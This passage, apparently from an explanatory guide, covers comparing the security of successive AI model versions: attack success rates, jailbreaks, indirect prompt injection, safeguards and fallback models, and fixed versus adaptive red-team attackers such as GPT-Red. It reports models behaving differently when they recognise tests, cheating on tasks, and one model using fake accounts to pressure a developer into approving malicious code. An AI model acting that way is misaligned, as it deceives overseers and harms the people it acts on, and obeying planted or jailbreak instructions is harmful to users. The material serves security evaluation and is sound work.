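# Comparing the security of successive AI model versions

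## What a security comparison between versions measures

The companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace those models every few months. Many people try to make the models misbehave, for instance by getting them to give instructions for a weapon or by making an email assistant act against its owner's interests, and a model's security is its resistance to these attempts. A security comparison between versions measures how that resistance changed when one model replaced another. A tester attacks both models in the same way and compares how many attacks succeed against each.

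### What counts as a new version

The largest version change is a new generation, such as OpenAI's move from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in September 2026. A point release is smaller, and the developer usually marks it with a decimal, as in GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. A developer can also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives safety results for an October update to two models that kept their names.

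OpenAI announced that update, but other updates are not announced. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a study of attacks on language models, reports that developers often strengthened a model's safety training "without release notes". The study therefore repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. An unannounced update also creates a new version, so a product name alone may not identify the model under test. The earlier model in a comparison is called the predecessor, however large or small the change between versions.

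### Attacks and defences

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It works badly when the same question can be innocent or dangerous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, which could be for the Fourth of July or for a bomb. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completion" training, which focuses on the safety of the answer and trains the model to be as helpful as safety allows.

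A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A reader asks for the murderer's name, and the model politely refuses. The reader then asks the model to play a librarian whose catalogue cards must contain the full plot, and the model writes a card that names the murderer. Real jailbreaks disguise requests about weapons or break-ins in a similar way.

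In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on another person's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page of restaurant reviews where the restaurant's owner has hidden a line telling any AI system to recommend the fish soup. The summary then recommends the soup. The user did nothing wrong and may never notice. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for a user's own attempts to override the developer's instructions. Below, "prompt injection" on its own means the indirect kind.

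Developers can also add protections around the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, lists input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before the model answers. FAR.AI uses "safeguards" for both these protections and refusal training. When comparing versions, it helps to reserve the word for the protections around the model, since a developer can change those without changing the model's training, or vice versa. A filter can also hide a weakness in the model.

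Developers and outside groups attack models to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. The attackers may be people or AI models. OpenAI, for example, uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to both train and test its models. Red-teaming results go into a system card, the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the main model without its production safeguards, which OpenAI says make jailbreaks much more difficult in practice. The scores therefore don't measure how hard the finished product is to jailbreak.

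### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Suppose a tester sends 200 attacks to the predecessor, each pursuing a different forbidden request, and 30 succeed. The ASR is 30/200, or 15%. The same 200 attacks succeed 22 times against the new version, for an ASR of 11%. The change is the new rate minus the old:

11% − 15% = −4 percentage points

A negative change in the attack success rate (ASR) means security improved, and a positive change means it got worse. Many developers instead publish the share of attacks that fail, under names such as "defender success rate". This is 100% minus the ASR, so higher is better.

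An overall improvement can hide a regression in one category of attack. Suppose 50 of the 200 attacks concern hacking, and that 5 of them succeeded against the predecessor and 10 against the new version. Successes among the other 150 fell from 25 to 12. The total then falls from 30 to 22, while the attack success rate for hacking requests doubles from 10% to 20%.

Despite its name, an ASR does not usually count attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it counts the attacker's goals, and that testers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. This matters a great deal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

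1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1% with one try and about 98% with 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The study gave one method 392 tries at each request and the other method only one, and concluded that the first was more effective. Because an ASR depends on the number of tries, or attempt budget, testers need to give two versions the same budget before subtracting one ASR from the other.

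### Percentage points and ratios

A change in ASR can be described in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, and the two descriptions can leave opposite impressions. For example, a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% doubles one model's ASR, while a rise from 40% to 41% increases another's by only 2.5%, even though the second rise is five times larger in percentage points.

| ASR, old → new | Change in points | Ratio, new to old | Extra successes per million tries | Average tries per success, old → new |
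|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% → 0.4% | +0.2 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 500 → 250 |
| 40% → 41% | +1.0 | 1.025 | 10,000 | 2.5 → 2.4 |

Measured in percentage points, the model at 41% has the larger regression, five times the size of the other model's. Measured as a ratio, its regression is very small, while the other model has become twice as easy to break. Both descriptions are correct. The ratio matters to an attacker who can keep trying, because it measures how much less work a successful attack takes. The difference in points matters to someone who expects a known volume of attacks and wants to know how many more will succeed.

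The ratio between two versions' results depends on whether one counts successful or blocked attacks. If the attack success rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, a developer that publishes defender success rates would show a drop from 99.8% to 99.6%, which few readers would notice. On a test of 500 attacks, the doubling is a change from one successful attack to two, which could easily be luck.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show the same thing with real figures. OpenAI reports that robustness against indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of less than four percentage points, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of its earlier level. On a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as a successful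 attack, the ASR fell by more than thirty points, from 41% to 8.5%, or about a fifth of its earlier level. The jailbreak result is therefore the larger improvement in percentage points, but the prompt injection result is much the larger as a ratio. The simplest remedy is to report the rates for both versions so that readers can calculate either measure.

### Why a new version does not inherit its predecessor's security

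Security test results for one version of a language model may not hold for the next. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training sets jointly, and retraining can shift any of them. Nobody can tell from the new numbers which refusals have weakened. In ordinary software, earlier results often still hold, at least in part, because a patch changes known lines of code. An engineer can read those lines, work out what they affect, and concentrate the testing there.

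The best measurements of this side effect concern ordinary tasks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, ran old and new versions of openly available models on the same questions and looked for "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Every new version was better on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but there were still negative flips. On one set of 500 short programming problems, across five updates, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. They also looked for a sign that would predict the flips, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Some signs helped on some kinds of task, but none was best on every kind.

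A small update is not necessarily safe. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller.

A recent case suggests that a new model version may not keep its predecessor's refusals. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, examined GPT-6.2 Astra, a point release, before it came out. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's biological filters off. Under the same conditions, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The full production safeguards still blocked every request, so testing only the finished product would have missed the change. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of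 the requests with the filters off.

Weaknesses can survive retraining. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unmodified on the new model. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found that newer versions in some model families were not always more secure overall. Because a new version may keep an old weakness and lose a defence, only testing it can show how secure it is.

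### Who needs the comparison

Developers need a security comparison between versions to decide whether a model is ready for release. They want detailed results for each type of attack, early enough to retrain the model or strengthen a filter. Some of this testing is routine. For example, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model, much as software engineers rerun old tests to check that a bug has not come back.

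A customer with a working product faces the narrower question of whether to upgrade. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the security start-up SPLX reported that the older model was safer in several set-ups, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). SPLX sells AI security, so it had some reason to find problems. But its result is at least the right kind of evidence for a customer, because it depends on the set-up. A company that runs a model with its own instructions and tools wants to know how the two versions compare under those conditions, and an average in a system card may be of little help.

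Regulators need to know how secure a model is more than how much it has improved. A model whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60% to 40% has improved but is still easy to break. For this reason, FAR.AI criticizes developers' habit of comparing each model with its predecessor. It ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each developer could have reported an improvement over its previous model without revealing that gap. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write a common minimum security level into their purchasing rules and use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets. Comparing versions would still help regulators notice when a new version falls below a minimum that its predecessor met.

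### What the comparison leaves out

System cards also report several quantities that are easily confused with security. A chapter on "cybersecurity capabilities" covers how well the model can hack, not how well it resists attack. A chapter on "alignment" mostly covers what the model does when nobody is attacking it, such as going beyond its instructions or hiding a failure from its user.

These quantities can move together. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking on OpenAI's own scale. It also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. With GPT-6.2, the quantities moved in different directions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's summary: hacking ability was the highest of any model the company had released, most alignment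 scores were about the same as before, and jailbreak resistance had regressed, so OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. Neither "safer" nor "less safe" describes that release well. Hacking ability also affects how much a regression in jailbreak resistance matters, because the better a model is at breaking into computers, the more an attacker gains from each successful jailbreak, even if the attack success rate stays the same.

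A comparison should measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, separately from attack success rate (ASR). A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a fall in ASR is worth much less if the new version has also stopped answering harmless questions about chemistry.

The comparison follows a fixed order because an early mistake undermines the later steps. The tester specifies which two systems to compare and what stays the same between them, chooses the attacks, and defines what counts as a successful attack. The tester then checks whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. If it is, and the new version is worse, the developer has to decide whether to fix the model, add a safeguard, delay the release or accept the loss of security, and then report what it found.

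## Stating which two systems are compared

### When two attack success rates are comparable

A tester who sends 200 attacks to a model wants to know about more than those 200. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate. The tester counts successes in a sample to learn how likely success is across all attacks of that kind. That underlying probability depends on the target and its settings, the forbidden requests, the attacks, and the rule for success. If any of these changes, the ASR estimates a different quantity. A comparison between versions is after this one:

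change = α(new version; requests, attacks, rule) − α(old version; requests, attacks, rule)

Here α is the probability of success, and everything after the semicolon is the same on both sides.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. In their medical analogy, a new treatment can't be called superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, and enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison. The second, "measurement validity", requires each ASR to measure its own probability accurately. This condition fails if the requests are not really forbidden, as in one published set of "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also fails if the grader misjudges one model's replies more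 often than the other's.

Comparing 392 tries with a single try does not meet the first condition. The study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, and 31% for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the method on Llama 2 models. With one try per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The more random settings helped only when the attacker had 49 tries and needed one to succeed, so most of the method's apparent advantage came from repeated tries.

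Mistakes like this are easier to miss between two versions of a model, because the systems have almost the same name.

### Snapshot or product name

A product name can cover several systems in turn, whereas a snapshot is a dated, unchanging copy of a model. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, withdrew the model. It returned on 1 July under the same name with a new classifier, a program that screens messages. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". A tester who tried the technique on "Claude Fable 5" in June and again in July would have found a large improvement. But the model itself had not changed, as the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage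 Is in the Table Now*.

Before a release, the tester may have only an unfinished snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mostly covers the final snapshot, but the attacks on the model's safeguards used an earlier one. Anthropic is confident that those results apply to the final snapshot, since the safeguards work much the same way on every snapshot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also compared a pre-release copy of Opus 5 with released copies of older models.

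Testing early is sensible if the results are meant to influence the release. But two snapshots can behave very differently, as SecureBio found with the two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested. A tester with only an early snapshot should say so and repeat at least part of the test on the released model.

### Which predecessor

The best predecessor to compare against is usually the model that the new one replaces for its users. Version numbers are a poor guide to which model that is. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so the numbering skipped 4.9. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 share Opus 5's number but belong to different product lines.

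The choice of predecessor can change the result considerably. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests in seven languages through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Opus 5 gave harmful help in 3.66% of cases, against 2.54% for Opus 4.8 and 3.35% for Sonnet 5. The rate of harmful help therefore rose by 44% if Opus 4.8 is the predecessor, and by 9% if it is Sonnet 5. These were mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreak tests.

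When version numbers skip, the tester should check whether any version in between reached users. If none did, the last released version is the predecessor. If one did but a customer never adopted it, that customer should compare the new model with the one it currently runs.

Including an older version also makes a gradual decline in security easier to see. Suppose the ASR goes from 10% to 12%, 14% and 16% over four releases. Each step is small enough to dismiss as noise, yet attacks succeed 60% more often against the last model than the first. AISI, for example, compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.7 as well as Opus 4.8.

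### The model alone or with its safeguards

Suppose 20% of attacks succeed against a model, and a filter blocks three quarters of those. The attack success rate (ASR) is 20% without the filter and 5% with it. A tester who attacks the predecessor without a filter and the new version with one will report a drop of 15 percentage points, even if the two models are identical.

Anthropic's naming makes it easy to compare systems that differ in more than version. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their November successors. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable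 5.2 would therefore mix the effect of new training with that of added safeguards.

A developer may also loosen its safeguards on purpose. Fable 5's filters blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic let Opus 5 answer them because looking for bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. It made the same change for Fable 5.1. If a test still counted those requests as forbidden, the policy change would look like a regression.

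Attacking the old and new models without safeguards tests whether training made the new one more resistant, while attacking the finished products tests what an attacker will face after the upgrade. A developer can run both tests. An outside tester often can't switch the safeguards off, and should then describe the result as a change in the product.

### When an older model answers

Fable 5's safeguards caused another problem by sometimes replacing the model partway through a test. Classifiers screened each request, and any flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Through the API, the sender got a refusal or could choose to have Opus 4.8 try the request.

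*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent organisations treated these requests differently when they measured Fable 5's abilities. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, so the score measures the combined system that a customer gets. About 8% of the firm's tasks went to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 came first on the firm's index.

Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The second set measures what Fable 5 will do by itself with its filters on. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

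Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those on which Opus 4.8 stepped in. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group, 17.6% for the second, and 22.0% overall. The 22.8% comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but it covers only tasks that did not trigger the filters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

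These tests measured ability, so a refusal counted against the model. In a security test, a refusal is a success for the defender, and the scoring choice can matter even more. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to Fable 5 and the filters flag 90 of them. Opus 4.8 answers those 90 in Fable 5's place, and 9 of them succeed. Fable 5 answers the other 10, and 2 of them succeed.

| How the tester treats the 90 flagged attacks | ASR | What it measures |
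|---|---|---|
| Counts them as blocked | 2/100 = 2% | Fable 5 with its filters and no fallback |
| Grades Opus 4.8's replies | 11/100 = 11% | The product that passes requests to Opus 4.8 |
| Leaves them out | 2/10 = 20% | Fable 5 on the attacks that got past its filters |

All three figures are correct, but the difference between any two of them is not meaningful. If the tester leaves out the flagged attacks, they may be comparing the two models on different attacks, because the two versions' filters may flag different ones. If Opus 4.8 is the predecessor, the tester is comparing it with itself on every attack it answers in place of Fable 5.

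The same problem appears in real results. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Anthropic also ran a broad set of simulated conversations with Opus 5, once alone and once with safeguards that could pass requests to Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on, Opus 5 scored worse on several measures, including willingness to help with forbidden hacking.

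Anthropic argues that the full system is still safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed with an attack success rate (ASR), which counts successes regardless of how useful each one was. A tester should at least record which model produced each reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so some testers had to search the logs.

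### System prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's conversation. Anthropic tests its models through the API without a system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer service, with one that includes safety instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got harmful help, which is 100% minus Anthropic's published "harmless response rate". The last two rows deliberately mix the two test conditions.

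| Opus 4.8 tested on | Opus 5 tested on | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | API | 2.54% | 3.66% | +1.12 |
| claude.ai | claude.ai | 1.21% | 1.46% | +0.25 |
| API | claude.ai | 2.54% | 1.46% | −1.08 |
| claude.ai | API | 1.21% | 3.66% | +2.45 |

Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 when both were tested through the API and when both were tested on claude.ai. Comparing Opus 4.8 through the API with Opus 5 on claude.ai instead shows an improvement, about as large as the decline in the API-only comparison. Comparing Opus 4.8 on claude.ai with Opus 5 through the API makes harmful help appear to triple.

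Even matched comparisons can rank the same two models differently. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about child safety, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86% of the time through the API, compared with 89% for Opus 4.8. On claude.ai, Opus 5 scored higher, at 99% compared with 96%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so either difference could be due to chance, and Anthropic calls the two models comparable.

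A system prompt can affect security even if it has nothing to do with safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreaks against seven open models that had no special instructions. They then sent the same jailbreaks to these models with a system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious or an extraverted one. The ASR of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while the ASR of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every prompt, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the difference.

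These are small, older models, and the newest ones may vary less. But the effect of a given personality also depended on the model and the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the ASR of one attack by 56 points and didn't change the ASR of another. Both versions therefore need the same system prompt, but the result may hold only for that prompt. Customers should test with their own prompt, and developers should test with several.

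### Reasoning effort and sampling

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. More reasoning might help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, or help it work out how to comply with one. If the predecessor was tested with little reasoning and the new version with much more, the tester can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of training.

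Anthropic averages its API results over runs with reasoning on and off, but for models that always reason it uses only runs with reasoning on. This difference could explain part of a gap between a model that always reasons and one that doesn't. Opus 5 always reasons on claude.ai but not in all of its API runs, so the system prompt may not account for the whole gap between its API and claude.ai results.

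AISI ran all the Claude models it tested at the same very high reasoning setting and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. Matching the settings makes the comparison cleaner. A customer who will use the default settings should test those too, since the developer may have changed them between versions.

Temperature matters most when the attacker has many tries. In the Llama 2 experiments, raising the temperature had little effect on whether a single try succeeded, but it made at least one of 49 tries much more likely to succeed. Two versions tested at different temperatures could therefore look equally secure after one try but very different after 49.

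### Tools and agent software

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a web page telling the agent to forward its user's bank statements. If the older version could send email and the new version can only read it, the attack will fail against the new version no matter how susceptible it is to planted instructions.

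The software around the model matters too. It passes the results of each action back to the model and may ask the user to approve risky steps. Adding an approval step between versions would lower the ASR even if the model stayed the same. With Fable 5, for example, the same flagged request could end in a refusal through the API but in an answer from Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

If the new version comes with new agent software, the tester can first run both models in the old software to isolate the effect of changing the model, then run each model in its own software to measure the effect of the whole upgrade. Some models work badly in software built for another model, and an agent that can't finish its ordinary task may also fail to carry out the attacker's. So the tester should check that both versions can do the ordinary task before counting successful attacks.

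### Models that recognise a test

Testers can't control whether a model detects that it is being tested. A model that does may behave differently from how it would with a real user, and newer models are better at spotting tests. AISI gave Claude models pairs of records, one from real use and one an imitation, and asked which was real. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 5 95%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to findings that Anthropic reprinted in July 2026.

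Later figures show the same pattern. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. Anthropic found such cases in 32% of test conversations for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 96% isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures, because noticing a possible test is a much lower bar than acting on it.

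A rise in recognition can look like a rise in security. Suppose two versions are equally easy to attack: each gives in 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and 2% when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 30% of tests and the new one 80%. The measured ASRs are then

old: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

new: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The ASR has halved, and a real attacker would notice no difference.

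*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a gap of this kind between two real versions. In a small experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated on a task 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%, a gap of 23 points. After peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%, and the gap doubled to 46 points. The result is tentative, covers only one task, and concerns cheating rather than giving in to an attacker.

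The problem may be smaller for jailbreaks. A model that refuses because it recognises an attack would refuse a real attacker too. But the measurement is inaccurate when the model reacts to something a real attack would lack, such as an obviously invented company. Prompt injection tests are probably more prone to this error because they often need a simulated office or website.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, either. Google DeepMind researchers found that the effect depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. Gemini behaved less ethically when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle. A newer model could therefore look worse in a test than it is in use.

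Developers and evaluators can disagree about why newer models do better on a test. In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that it was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

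Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. AISI and Anthropic have worked on making test environments more realistic. In AISI's main test, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test only 9.8% of the time, which AISI credits mainly to these methods. But this is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, since it could pick out the real record 95% of the time when asked. Testers can also run each attack with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did, and see whether the gap between versions changes. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests while giving little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour.

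Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning shows it believed everything was simulated. Mythos 5's stated reasons for that belief were often invalid. A successful attack should therefore count in full, while a blocked attack deserves less weight if the model seems to have recognised the test.

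### A specification sheet

A tester can fill in this sheet for both versions before sending the first attack.

| Item | What to write down | If the versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the test concerns the model or the whole product | Run a separate comparison for each |
| Model | Snapshot name, or product name and test dates | Expected, but check that each stayed the same throughout |
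| Predecessor | Which model, and why | Add an older version if numbers skip or small losses may have built up |
| Safeguards | Which are on, and what they are meant to block | Retest with matching safeguards; separate out requests the developer now allows |
| Flagged requests | Whether they count as blocked, go to another model or drop out | Score both versions by one rule, and record which model answered |
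| System prompt | The full text | Retest with the same text |
| Reasoning and temperature | The exact settings | Retest at shared settings, then at each version's defaults |
| Tools and agent software | Tools, software version and approval steps | Run both models in the old software first |
| Attacks and scoring | Requests, attacks, tries per request, rule for success and grader | Do not subtract the ASRs |
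| Test recognition | How often each version recognises the test, and how the tester measured it | Publish both rates beside the ASRs |

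## Choosing the attacks: fixed sets, adaptive attackers and human experts

Once both systems are specified, the tester has to decide how to attack them, and the choice can change which version looks more secure. There are three common designs. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that the tester prepares in advance and sends unchanged to every version, which shows whether known attacks still work. An adaptive attacker starts afresh on each version and rewrites its attacks in response to the replies, which shows how hard each version is to break now. A tester can also time human experts as they try to break each version, which measures how many hours of skilled work a break takes.

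### Fixed attack sets

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, and the tester can see exactly which attacks started or stopped working because both versions face the same ones. Good attacks are hard to find. One source is the public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe one from 2025 in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the user's task, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to provoke.

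The organisers built a test set of 2,679 attacks by taking up to nine successful attacks for each model-scenario pair. They then reran the set on all 13 models and on two others. Many attacks failed the second time, even on the model they had first beaten. A tester therefore has to replay the set on the predecessor as well as on the new version. Assuming that attacks which once worked on the predecessor still do would overstate its attack success rate (ASR) and make the new version look better than it is.

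The score also depends heavily on where the attacks came from. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Testing Opus 4.5 with the Qwen attacks alone would have given an ASR of zero, yet the competitors broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

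### Why a fixed set favours the newer version

The developer may have trained the new version on the attacks in the fixed set, or on similar ones. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. This is good for security, but it can make the set unreliable for judging the developer's next model.

Such training can have a large effect. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Between these two versions, OpenAI had trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks. A gain like that could mean that the new model is harder to attack in general, or only that it has learned to recognise this kind of attack.

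To find out which, a developer can keep some attacks out of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It also kept some datasets, and all of agentic coding, out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. So the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though far from completely.

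Even if the developer never saw the attacks, a set collected on older models puts those models at a disadvantage, especially if it consists of attacks that beat the predecessor. Attackers look for weaknesses in the model they are attacking. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine models at once, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and many did not transfer well. A new version may have its own weaknesses that nobody was looking for when the set was made.

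The 2025 competition gives a sense of how much this can matter. Of the 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But of the two models, competitors had attacked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so none of the attacks were made for Gemini 3 Pro. With a limit of nine per scenario, at most 369 were made for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked again, the others would have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36% of the time, so the attacks made for that model explain only part of the improvement.

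Anthropic faced the same problem when it released Claude Sonnet 5. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks for a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic published both models' scores but warned that they were not directly comparable.

Because a fixed set favours the new version, it is better at revealing regressions than at proving improvements. A new version that does worse despite this advantage is probably less secure, but one that does better still needs testing against attacks made for it.

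### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker can be a person or a program. GPT-Red, a language model, works much like a human red-teamer. It receives a goal, such as getting an agent to leak private data, and a place where it may write, such as the body of one email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the response and revises the draft. When it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and only that version counts.

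OpenAI trained GPT-Red by pitting it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent products.

On a copy of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI had not used these scenarios to train GPT-Red. Not all of the gap is due to GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-5.1 also joined the original competition only for the last wave, so the human red-teamers had less time to study it. Wallace and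 colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Regardless of its strength, an automated attacker has an advantage over a human in comparing versions because it can start from the same blank state on both, with the same goals and the same number of tries. A person who has spent a week attacking the predecessor brings what they learned to the new version.

The attacker still has to be equally well prepared for both versions. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade practised on the test scenarios against an earlier set of models, including Sonnet 4.6, before it attacked the latest ones. Anthropic again warns that Sonnet 4.6's score is not comparable with the others. A test whose attacker has practised on the old model but not the new one has much of the same bias as a fixed set of attacks.

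### When the attacker improves too

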